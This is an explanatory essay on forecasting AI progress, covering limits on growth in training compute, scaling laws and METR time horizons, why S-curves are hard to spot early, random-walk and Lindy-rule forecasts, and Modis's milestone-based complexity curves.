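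Developers could respond by adding chips faster, but they all buy from the same supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, found that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which grew 2.3-fold.

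A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total supply only if the company takes a larger share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their computing power grew fivefold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, and a 25% share would reach 100% in two years. After that, Epoch AI writes, further scaling "would require an economic transformation".

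Companies could also move chips from experiments to the final training run, which may account for only about a tenth of their spending on research computing. But they need those experiments to find better algorithms.

### Money, power and factories

The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. It estimates that this spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Such growth cannot last. By the ceiling formula, $40 billion growing fourfold a year would exceed the output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, in less than six years. Investors will presumably stop much earlier.

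Most of the data centres belong to large cloud companies. Their capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Companies can spend more than they earn by borrowing or selling shares, but only while lenders and shareholders expect AI revenue to catch up. So far, customers' use of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. This growth brings in revenue but leaves fewer chips for training.

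Power and construction set a slower pace. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, and a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At that rate, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by then, so the record will fall behind the trend unless another site is larger.

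Chip supply depends on factories that take years to build. A leading-edge factory costs around $20 billion, and under an old industry rule named after the investor Arthur Rock, that cost doubles about every four years. As costs rise, fewer firms can compete, and each must be confident of selling enormous numbers of chips before it builds. Memory is a separate bottleneck because three companies make almost all the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Memory speed per dollar has also improved far more slowly than arithmetic speed per dollar.

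In a 2024 report, Epoch AI examined four limits on training: power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (the delay as signals travel between chips). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run with a public estimate in early 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's figure is 400 times larger, or 8.6 doublings. At the present rate of one doubling every 5.2 months, the largest runs would reach it in the spring of 2029, less than four years after Grok 4's release.

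Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, also of Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that investors will hesitate before then, because nobody will commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once on uncertain returns. They expect companies to build, sell the product and look at the revenue before deciding on the next step. Larger projects also take longer to complete, so each step delays the next by more. A forum essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. It also predicts that natural text for training will run out at about the same time.

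Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic. It argues that scaling will probably continue through 2030, though it would need an unprecedented amount of infrastructure. This conflicts less with the other forecasts than it seems to, because training runs can keep getting larger while their growth rate falls. Extending an exponential curve assumes that the growth rate stays constant.

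### How compute becomes capability

Developers have kept buying computing power because its effect on models is unusually regular. Scaling laws describe how a language model's error in predicting text falls as training compute rises:

error = a·C^(−α),

where C is training compute, a is a constant, and error means the part that more training could still remove. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, said that halving this error takes a million times as much compute. That puts α at about 0.05, so ten times the compute reduces the error by only 11%. Fivefold growth reduces it by about 8% a year and halves it in 8.6 years. To keep improving at the same pace, developers have to keep multiplying their compute, and this is why Ord calls it "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

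Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Researchers include this gain in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the central value Epoch AI uses, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the error halves in about five years.

Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do for its users. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) looked at METR's time horizon instead, and estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute multiplies it by about 2.8 if the algorithms stay the same. A small improvement in prediction can accompany a large improvement in useful work, so Ord's pessimism is compatible with METR's steep curve.

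### What a compute slowdown would do to AI

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute C:

Y = F(A·C).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Here λ measures how much more computing power speeds up the search for better algorithms, and β how much harder the search becomes as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, so algorithms end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also grow at the same rate, then

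growth of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth of compute,

where γ, about 0.45, is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra training compute. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Algorithms cannot fill the gap, because their progress also depends on growing compute. When the authors let human researchers contribute as well, the horizon's growth still falls by about 45%.

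They turned this into dates using OpenAI's spending plans from September 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On that path, AI systems reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

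The equations depend on γ staying constant, which was tested on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. One common slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each group of results, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently Meta had trained the larger Llama models. But the slope flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. Two families are a small sample, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

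A more serious problem is that the argument assumes the time horizon grows at a constant rate, but METR's later figures, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at less than half the long-run figure. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Either the recent figures overstate the change, or something other than growth in total compute drove it.

Ord's case for a slowdown suggests what that might have been. Companies had begun to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from its successes. This first took a small part of the training budget, so developers could increase spending on it much faster than the budget itself. In 2026 Ord estimated that they could expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computing power as ordinary training, and perhaps tenfold again with larger budgets.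 After that, it can grow only as fast as total computing power. He also doubts that gains on checkable tasks carry over to all other work, and notes that letting models compute for longer on each answer quickly becomes expensive. He expected only a modest slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Critics reply that effective compute would still grow a lot even if spending stayed flat. Better hardware alone would raise training compute about 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow tenfold roughly every 18 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes a middle position, suggesting that limits on compute will probably slow the horizon's growth somewhat and that more investment in algorithms will offset part of the slowdown.

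The two sides disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving without ever more compute for experiments. The table shows the difference this makes, starting from a seven-month doubling time for the horizon, fivefold growth in training compute and threefold progress in algorithms, with γ held constant.

| Yearly growth of training compute | What has happened | Doubling time if algorithms slow in step | Doubling time if algorithms still improve threefold |
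|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The trend since 2020 continues | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3.6-fold | Runs stop getting longer | 9 months | 8 months |
| 2.5-fold | Training grows only with the world's chip supply | 12 months | 9 months |
| 1.5-fold | Spending stops growing | 28 months | 13 months |

For the milder slowdowns, the assumption about algorithms changes the doubling time by no more than about three months. An end to the growth in runs alone would be hard to detect in METR's data, where the choice of starting year already changes the doubling time by more than that. The two assumptions lead to very different futures only when spending stalls. It is hard to tell from the historical record which is right, because compute and algorithms have improved together throughout it. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, has a 95% interval from about 2-fold to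 37-fold. They also assume that AI systems won't do enough of the research themselves to speed up algorithmic progress without more chips.

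## Can a slowdown be seen before it happens?

Growth data alone rarely reveal a slowdown before it is well under way. A logistic curve that has reached 5% of its ceiling lies only 5% below an exponential, and other S-curves stay closer still. Forecasters do better when they know the ceiling from an outside source, such as the size of a population or the world's supply of chips. Without such a source, they can extend the trend and state how wrong such extensions have been in the past, or guess from the trend's age how long it will last.

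### The gap below the exponential

Let p = x/K be the share of its ceiling that a logistic process has reached. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

x / (1 − x/K) = A·e^(rt),

where A is a constant set by the starting value and the ceiling. The right-hand side is an exponential, which we can call E. It is the exponential that the process follows early on, while x/K is close to zero. Multiplying out gives

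x = E·(1 − p).

The process therefore lies below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction p.

The same equation gives the date of the inflection point. There p is one half and x is K/2, so E equals K. Growth peaks at the moment when the exponential would have reached the ceiling. If the ceiling is m times higher and the early data are the same, the exponential needs log₂(m) more doublings to get there:

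delay = log₂(m) × doubling time.

If a quantity doubles every four months, a ceiling 1,000 times higher delays its inflection point by ten doublings, or about 40 months. The table shows one such quantity as its growth slows.

| Share of ceiling reached, and gap below the exponential | Current doubling time in months | Months until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 27 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 17 |
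| 10% | 4.4 | 13 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 6 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 0 |

Measurements of AI are far too noisy to detect the deviations in the early rows. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon reached 47% below the central estimate. A single measurement that uncertain would not stand out from the exponential until growth had almost peaked. Combining measurements of many systems reduces the random error, but not errors that affect the whole series, such as those from an unrepresentative set of tasks. A forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted several shapes of curve to these data and found that the data could not show which was right.

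For optimists, this means that a line on a logarithmic chart can look almost perfectly straight only 17 months before the inflection point. A very high ceiling also delays that point less than it seems to. Sceptics gain little by pointing out that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, because this is equally true of a ceiling just above today's systems and of one far beyond human ability. Suppose a sceptic puts the ceiling at ten times the present level and an optimist puts it at 10,000 times. They disagree enormously about how capable AI will become, but their dates for the inflection point differ by little more than three years.

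### An S-curve need not be logistic

These results hold only for logistic curves, and real growth may slow in some other way. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong makes this point in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (2021). ("Sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve.) A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three perfect measurements would be enough to determine it, but only for someone who already knew that the curve was logistic.

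The shape of the curve depends on the damping term, the part of the growth equation that slows growth as x rises. On a logistic curve this term is 1 − x/K. Armstrong explains it with an epidemic in which everyone has the same number of randomly chosen friends. Once half the population has caught the disease, half the friends an infected person meets can no longer catch it, so the percentage growth rate has halved. Real friends tend to know one another, and people change their behaviour out of fear, so the true damping term differs from the logistic one. The form of the damping term may have no visible effect on the early data.

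Changing the damping term to 1 − (x/K)⁴, which stays near 1 for longer and then drops quickly, makes the slowdown harder to see in advance. At half its ceiling, this curve is less than 2% below the matching exponential. On a logistic curve, a 5% gap leaves more than four doublings before the inflection point. This curve reaches its inflection point with a gap of only about 5%, at 67% of the ceiling, so the quantity can then rise by only another half.

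Early data can come from a different process than later data. The first people to buy a new product are often enthusiasts, and their purchases are little help in predicting whether more cautious buyers will follow.

Armstrong thinks the ceiling is sometimes easier to find than the turning point, if forecasters use evidence from outside the curve. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are in the population. When the ceiling is known, he suggests extending the pure exponential up to it and then estimating how much later the real turning point will come. The 200-fold limit on further gains in chips' energy efficiency also rests on outside evidence, since it did not depend on any bend in the historical data.

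### What tests of curve fitting found

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis added noise to artificial data from known logistic curves, then fitted about 35,000 S-curves to see how well the fits recovered the true values. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the truth, with 90% confidence (Modis later gave 95%). But data that cover half the curve already reach the inflection point, when a warning is of little use. The simulated data were also known to be logistic, which forecasters can't assume about real data.

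Modis (2007), who by his own count had fitted more than 15,000 logistic curves, warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings and that noisier data make the bias worse. To compensate, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He points out that this is within the expected error, though the miss was in the direction of the bias.

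Modis also requires a reason to expect logistic growth, namely that something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. He says a good fit to a large part of the curve can substitute for that reason, but a good fit to only the early part cannot, because an exponential would fit equally well. The forecaster must also choose which data to fit. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got "dramatically different" forecasts. Which one to believe depends on whether Microsoft is a passing or a permanent phenomenon, and that can't be determined from the revenue figures.

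Data that have visibly begun to bend may be heading for a peak or only for slower exponential growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Predictability*, using the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Their model, in which healthy people move in and out of lockdown, produces a downward bend in both cases. If the lockdown is strict enough, infections peak and then fall. If it is slightly too weak, infections keep growing exponentially at a lower rate until the disease runs short of people to infect.

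The model, fitted to data up to 29 March 2020, matched the past closely and gave only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. The government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which may have caused the peak, so the outcome does not show that the forecast was wrong. When the researchers repeated the exercise with simulated data that contained no noise, a wide range of futures still fitted the data, and adding more days did not always narrow the range. A logistic curve does not show this uncertainty, because once it bends, it always flattens.

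A bend in an AI trend would be just as ambiguous. The slowdown in computing power that Whitfill and colleagues model would make the time horizon double more slowly but would not cap it. On a chart, its first year might look exactly like the start of a plateau.

### Plateaus that came late, and one that came

Forecasters who know that growth must end are often tempted to end it now. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the American blogger Scott Alexander collects examples. One is solar power. Edition after edition of the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency publishes, showed yearly additions of solar capacity levelling off or even falling back from the latest figure, while actual additions kept growing. (The agency calls these lines scenarios and not forecasts, but many readers took them as forecasts.)

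Falling birth rates are another example. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that the decline in various countries would soon slow, but the rates kept falling about as fast as before. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so the UN was right that the decline must flatten, but it had no good way to predict when. Alexander thinks South Korea's rate may have flattened in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling. He also thinks the S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted to METR's data predicts a plateau too early.

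Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't tell us how often forecasts of an early plateau are wrong. His essay also includes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record climbed for decades as jets replaced propellers and better engines replaced the first jets. An American SR-71 spy plane set the current record, about 3,500 kilometres per hour, in 1976. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15, launched in midair from a bomber, had flown twice as fast in 1967. But no government or airline wanted faster aircraft enough to pay for them. Someone studying engines in 1970 would have found plenty of room for improvement and missed the reason the record would soon stop rising.

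### Chains of S-curves

The airspeed record was a chain of S-curves, in which the speeds reached with each kind of engine levelled off as a better kind took over. Such a chain can produce exponential growth that lasts much longer than the growth of any single technology. If every new technology arrives ten years after the last, follows a curve of the same shape and has a ceiling ten times higher, the whole pattern repeats every ten years at ten times the scale. The total then grows tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years, and on a logarithmic chart it looks like a straight line with small waves.

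The chain of S-curves is exponential only because the ceilings rise by a constant multiple at constant intervals. If they rose by a constant amount instead, say 10, 20 and 30, the total would grow roughly linearly. If each successor took longer to arrive than the last, growth would slow even if every technology were still ten times better than the one before. S-curves alone give no reason to expect such regularity, so Kurzweil needed a separate argument about feedback.

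Modis also describes chains of S-curves, and observes that a large S-curve can break down into a series of smaller ones. A long run of successions may therefore be the rising part of one larger S-curve, so five past successions don't guarantee a sixth. AI may already have been through one succession, when developers added reinforcement learning to ordinary training, but one is too few to establish the interval between successions.

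### Treating progress as a random walk

One alternative to choosing a curve is to measure how far simple extrapolations have missed in the past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + shock.

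Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and the shocks are random with standard deviation s. After a bad year, data that follow an ordinary trend line soon return to it, whereas in a random walk the loss is permanent and the trend continues from the new level.

To forecast, they start from the latest cost and extend the average change over the past m years. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is about

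s²·(τ + τ²/m),

apart from a correction for short records. The first term comes from shocks that pile up over time. The second comes from having misjudged the trend itself, an error that grows with every year the forecaster extends it. The two are equal when τ equals m. Beyond that point, when the forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, uncertainty about the trend is the larger problem.

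Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula by making forecasts from past years, using only the six years of data up to each one. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once the model included this correlation, it described the errors well.

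For transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year over 37 years, their method predicts a further fall of about 150-fold in ten years, with a 95% range from roughly 16-fold to 1,400-fold. For solar panels, which improved more slowly and less steadily, they gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

Their test also bears on whether exponentials tend to flatten. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. At longer range, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this. This gives sceptics modest support, but the typical trend did not level off.

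The sample makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will fail to improve significantly.

Changing the formula might not help much either. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared extrapolation over time with a rule that ties costs to the total number of units produced. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Both studies cover product costs, not the abilities of AI systems, so they offer a method for forecasting AI but no error rate. Applied to METR's data, which start in 2019, the formula implies that uncertainty about the trend would become the main source of forecast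 error about seven years ahead.

### The Lindy rule

Alexander's essay offers a rule for people who have no model at all. Under "true ignorance", he argues, they should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. This is the Lindy rule. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

T / (T + s).

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The rule therefore gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two years and an even chance of lasting until 2033. But the 95% interval for the time remaining is very wide, running from about two months to 273 years.

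The 22% also depends on what "about as long again" means. Alexander first says that this is true "on average" but later uses the median, and only the median gives 22%. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines the rule by the mean. Under the formula Cook (2012) gives for such lifetimes in *the lindy effect*, the survival probability must be squared for the mean remaining life to equal the present age. The chance of an end within two years then becomes 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

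A trend's age can help predict how much longer it will last. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. If the trend has survived for seven years, the chance is probably low. If every possible rate is equally likely at the outset, the probability that a trend of age T lasts another s years is exactly T/(T + s). The trend need not grow sturdier with age, since its survival is only evidence that its chance of ending was low all along. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows that the effect can arise even when the risk of ending rises over time. He also notes that experiments have confirmed it for some categories of things and not for others.

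The physicist Carlton Caves disputes an older version of the rule, published by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott in 1993. Gott argued that an observer has no reason to think the present is a special moment in a thing's life, and so should give the thing an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves replies that this argument works only while the age is unknown. Half of all dogs alive today may be in the first half of their lives, but a dog known to be 12 does not have an even chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves picked six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

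Caves accepts the rule as the best guess for something with no identifiable time scale, but dogs and most human institutions have one. Alexander would largely agree, since he prefers a detailed model wherever one exists and offers the rule to people who reject such models. They differ mainly over whether AI progress is mysterious enough for the rule to apply.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster growth that METR reports since 2024, it was little more than two years old in May 2026, and the rule gives it a 46% chance of ending within two years. Alexander's rule predicts when a trend will change shape, whether growth slows or speeds up, so part of the 22% covers futures in which AI advances faster than the trend.

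AI has some known time scales, including those set by the limits behind forecasts of a compute slowdown between 2027 and 2029. The Lindy rule doesn't account for them and gives about a one-in-three chance that the trend changes by the end of 2029. The chance is higher if the compute forecasts are even moderately convincing.

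## How does Modis measure and forecast complexity?

Theodore Modis infers complexity from the dates of major turning points in history, which he calls milestones. He treats all of them as equally important and takes a short gap between two of them as a sign that the first added a lot of complexity. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) found that the gaps since the Big Bang fit a logistic curve somewhat better than an exponential one. On that curve, complexity grew fastest around 1990 and the next milestone was due in the 2030s. He has since counted AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023, and now expects the next one around 2050. (The anthropologist Joseph Tainter uses the word "complexity" for the number of different parts and roles in a society, which is not what Modis measures.)

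### Thirteen lists of turning points

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he collected other people's lists. His sources include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer, and Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. With a list of his own, Modis had 13 lists and 302 dates, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

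The lists often differ. Their dates for the Big Bang, for example, range from 13 to 20 billion years ago. Modis therefore sorted all the dates into time intervals that get longer further back, and chose the lengths so that each interval contained one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical" milestone and the spread as its margin of error. This produced 28 milestones, most of which cover several events. Number 26, around 1900, includes radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. Number 27, around 1950, combines the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and number 28, in 1995, is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

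The data are sparsest for recent times, the period that matters most for a forecast. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and it puts all of modern science and technology into one entry dated to the present. Modis drew up the thirteenth list partly to fill this gap. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admits that the other twelve lists heavily influenced his own, that he supplied the dates for Boyer's, and that some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

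### From gaps to complexity

Modis starts from a definition:

importance = complexity added × years until the next milestone.

A milestone matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer before the next upheaval. He then assumes that every milestone on the list has the same importance, I. Dividing by the years gives

complexity added = I / years until the next milestone.

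Modis defends the assumption by arguing that he kept only milestones of the highest rank, which should differ little from one another. He has no separate measurement of importance, so each milestone's value depends only on the time until the next one. If the importance I equals 1, the milestone of 1950 added 1/45, or 0.022, to complexity, because the Internet followed 45 years later. The Industrial Revolution, with a gap of 123 years, added 0.008. The latest milestone has no value until another follows, so 28 milestones give 27 values.

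On an ordinary time axis, these values would stay close to zero for billions of years and then rise almost vertically. Modis puts the milestone number on the horizontal axis instead of the year. The step from milestone 3 to 4, which took almost two billion years, is then as wide as the step from 27 to 28, which took 45 years.

### Two curves through the same points

Modis fitted two curves to the 27 values. With n as the number of the milestone, the first is an exponential:

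complexity added = e^(a·n + b).

The second is the slope of a logistic curve:

complexity added = M·α / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀)))·(1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))].

Here M is the total complexity that all milestones will ever add, α sets how steeply the curve rises, and n₀ is its midpoint. Cumulative complexity follows an S-curve towards M. The complexity added by each milestone follows a bell curve that peaks at n₀ and then falls as steeply as it rose.

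| | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Degrees of freedom | 25 | 24 |
| Chance of a fit at least this poor if the curve is right | 30% | 70% |
| Peak | None | Milestone 27.89, about 1990 |

Chi-square is the sum of the squared distances between curve and data, each measured against the margin of error. For a correct curve, the total should be close to the degrees of freedom, which are the number of data points minus the number of adjustable constants. Both curves pass this test, and the logistic one does better. Modis warns that the test leaves out some errors, including any that come from treating the milestones as equally important.

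Modis (2024) points out in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that the exponential and logistic curves differ mainly at the last data point. With his published constants, the exponential curve gives a gap of 29 years after the 1950 milestone, and the logistic curve gives 42. The actual gap was 45 years. For the previous milestone, both curves give about 61 years, while the actual gap was 50.

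"Exponential" has an unusual meaning here. Modis's exponential grows by a constant factor per milestone, not per year. Each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is only 47% as long as the last. Gaps that shrink like this add up to a finite time. The curve puts the first gap after the Internet at 13.4 years, and all the later gaps together bring the total to

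13.4 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 25 years.

Infinitely many milestones would therefore have arrived by about 2020. In calendar time, this is hyperbolic growth, the same pattern as on Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart. Modis considers this result absurd and treats that as a second reason to prefer the logistic curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed the events in Kurzweil's book and produced a competing fit.

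As a check suggested by a reviewer of the 2002 paper, Modis also fitted his bell curve to the 13 "critical transitions" in Richard Coren's book *The Evolutionary Trajectory*, which run from the Big Bang to digital electronics. The midpoint fell around 1860. He considered this very close to 1990 for such a short list, but called the agreement "fortuitous", given the errors that neither fit accounts for.

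### The forecasts of 2002

To get a date from a curve, Modis divides 1 by the complexity the curve gives for a milestone. The result is the number of years until the next milestone. His original table labels these numbers "years from now", though they are gaps between milestones. In the text of the paper, he adds them up from 2000 and gets 2038, 2083 and 2152. The count should start from 1995, the date of the latest milestone, as it does in his later papers and in this table.

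| Milestone | Logistic: years since the last one | Logistic: date | Exponential: years since the last one | Exponential: date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 38 | 2033 | 13.4 | 2008 |
| 30 | 45 | 2078 | 6.3 | 2015 |
| 31 | 69 | 2146 | 3.0 | 2018 |
| 32 | 124 | 2270 | 1.4 | 2019 |
| 33 | 245 | 2515 | 0.7 | 2020 |

Under the logistic forecast, milestones keep arriving, but further and further apart. The forecast gives each milestone's date and the complexity it will add, but not what it will be. Modis has guessed that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and that the 2078 milestone could be teleportation or the creation of life.

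The two curves predicted different things for the years before 2020. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) wrote that the exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. In the paper based on his 2021 talk, he raised the count of missing milestones to five. He took this as confirmation that no singularity was coming. However, he relied on his own judgement of what counted as a milestone. He could have counted the smartphone or social media, but decided that nothing since 1995 ranked with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

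### Adding AI to the list

Two years after that talk, Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, identified AI as his next milestone. He dates it to 2023 because he dates milestones by when they begin to affect society, not by when they were first discovered. He also built a new data series that covers only human history, with 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI. The 128 underlying dates come mainly from Sagan, from Boyer, from a list Modis compiled with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and from 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions.

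Leaving out the milestones before fire hardly changes the fit, because they added little complexity. The values follow a plain exponential up to the Renaissance, so the shape of the bell curve depends heavily on the six most recent milestones. Modis fitted the curve once to all 128 dates and once to the 56 dates for events on more than one list. The next milestone falls in 2052 on the first fit and in 2050 on the second.

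AI arrived ten years before the logistic forecast of 2033 and fifteen years after the exponential forecast of 2008. The gap of 28 years was closer to the 38 years of the logistic forecast than to the 13 years of the exponential one, but it was shorter than any gap the 2002 logistic curve allowed. The bell curve peaks at M·α/4, so the shortest possible gap is 4/(M·α), or 37.6 years with the 2002 constants.

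The new fit raises the ceiling M by about a third and cuts the shortest possible gap to 26.6 years. It also moves the peak from just before the Internet to about 70% of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2015. Modis concludes that the new data reinforce his finding that complexity is at its maximum. But the estimated date of that maximum moved 25 years later in the 23 years between the two papers. This change is consistent with the bias towards low ceilings that Modis had warned of.

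### A worked example

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, prints a simpler list of the 14 milestones, which is enough to repeat the calculation. The constants of the fitted curve are M = 0.1849, α = 0.8119 and n₀ = 13.71. For AI, n is 14, which lies 0.29 above the midpoint. The product M·α is 0.150, and the two brackets under it are

(1 + e^(−0.235))·(1 + e^(0.235)) ≈ 4.06.

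AI should therefore add 0.150/4.06 ≈ 0.037, and the next milestone should follow 1/0.037 ≈ 27 years later, in 2050. The same steps give the fitted values for the earlier milestones.

| Milestone | Date | Years until the next | Complexity added | Complexity on the fitted curve | Years until the next on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 149 |
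| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 74 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 42 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 29 |
| AI | 2023 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 0.037 | 27 |

The measured values never decline. They rise, stay level once and rise again, so the downward half of the bell consists entirely of forecasts. Modis reports that the curve fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). The curve is close for the last two measured gaps but well off for modern physics, the milestone with the most scattered dates.

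Anyone who shares Modis's view of what counts as a milestone can easily test the forecast. A gap of 27 years is almost the shortest the new curve allows, so if another milestone of the same rank came in, say, 2035, Modis would have to raise the ceiling and postpone the peak again. After 2050, the curve puts the next milestones in 2085 and 2142.

Modis claims less in the 2026 paper than in the earlier ones. He calls the method a "heuristic indicator rather than a precise quantitative measure" and writes that it remains open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

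### Why Modis expects a ceiling

The data alone contain no decline, so Modis needs other reasons to expect one, and his first comes from biology. He argues that complexity breeds more complexity because a complex organism creates openings for others, much as rabbits in a meadow produce more rabbits. But the biologist Stuart Kauffman found that a network with too many connections adapts as poorly as one with too few, which he called a "complexity catastrophe". Modis therefore treats the total complexity that a system can survive as the limited resource that logistic growth requires.

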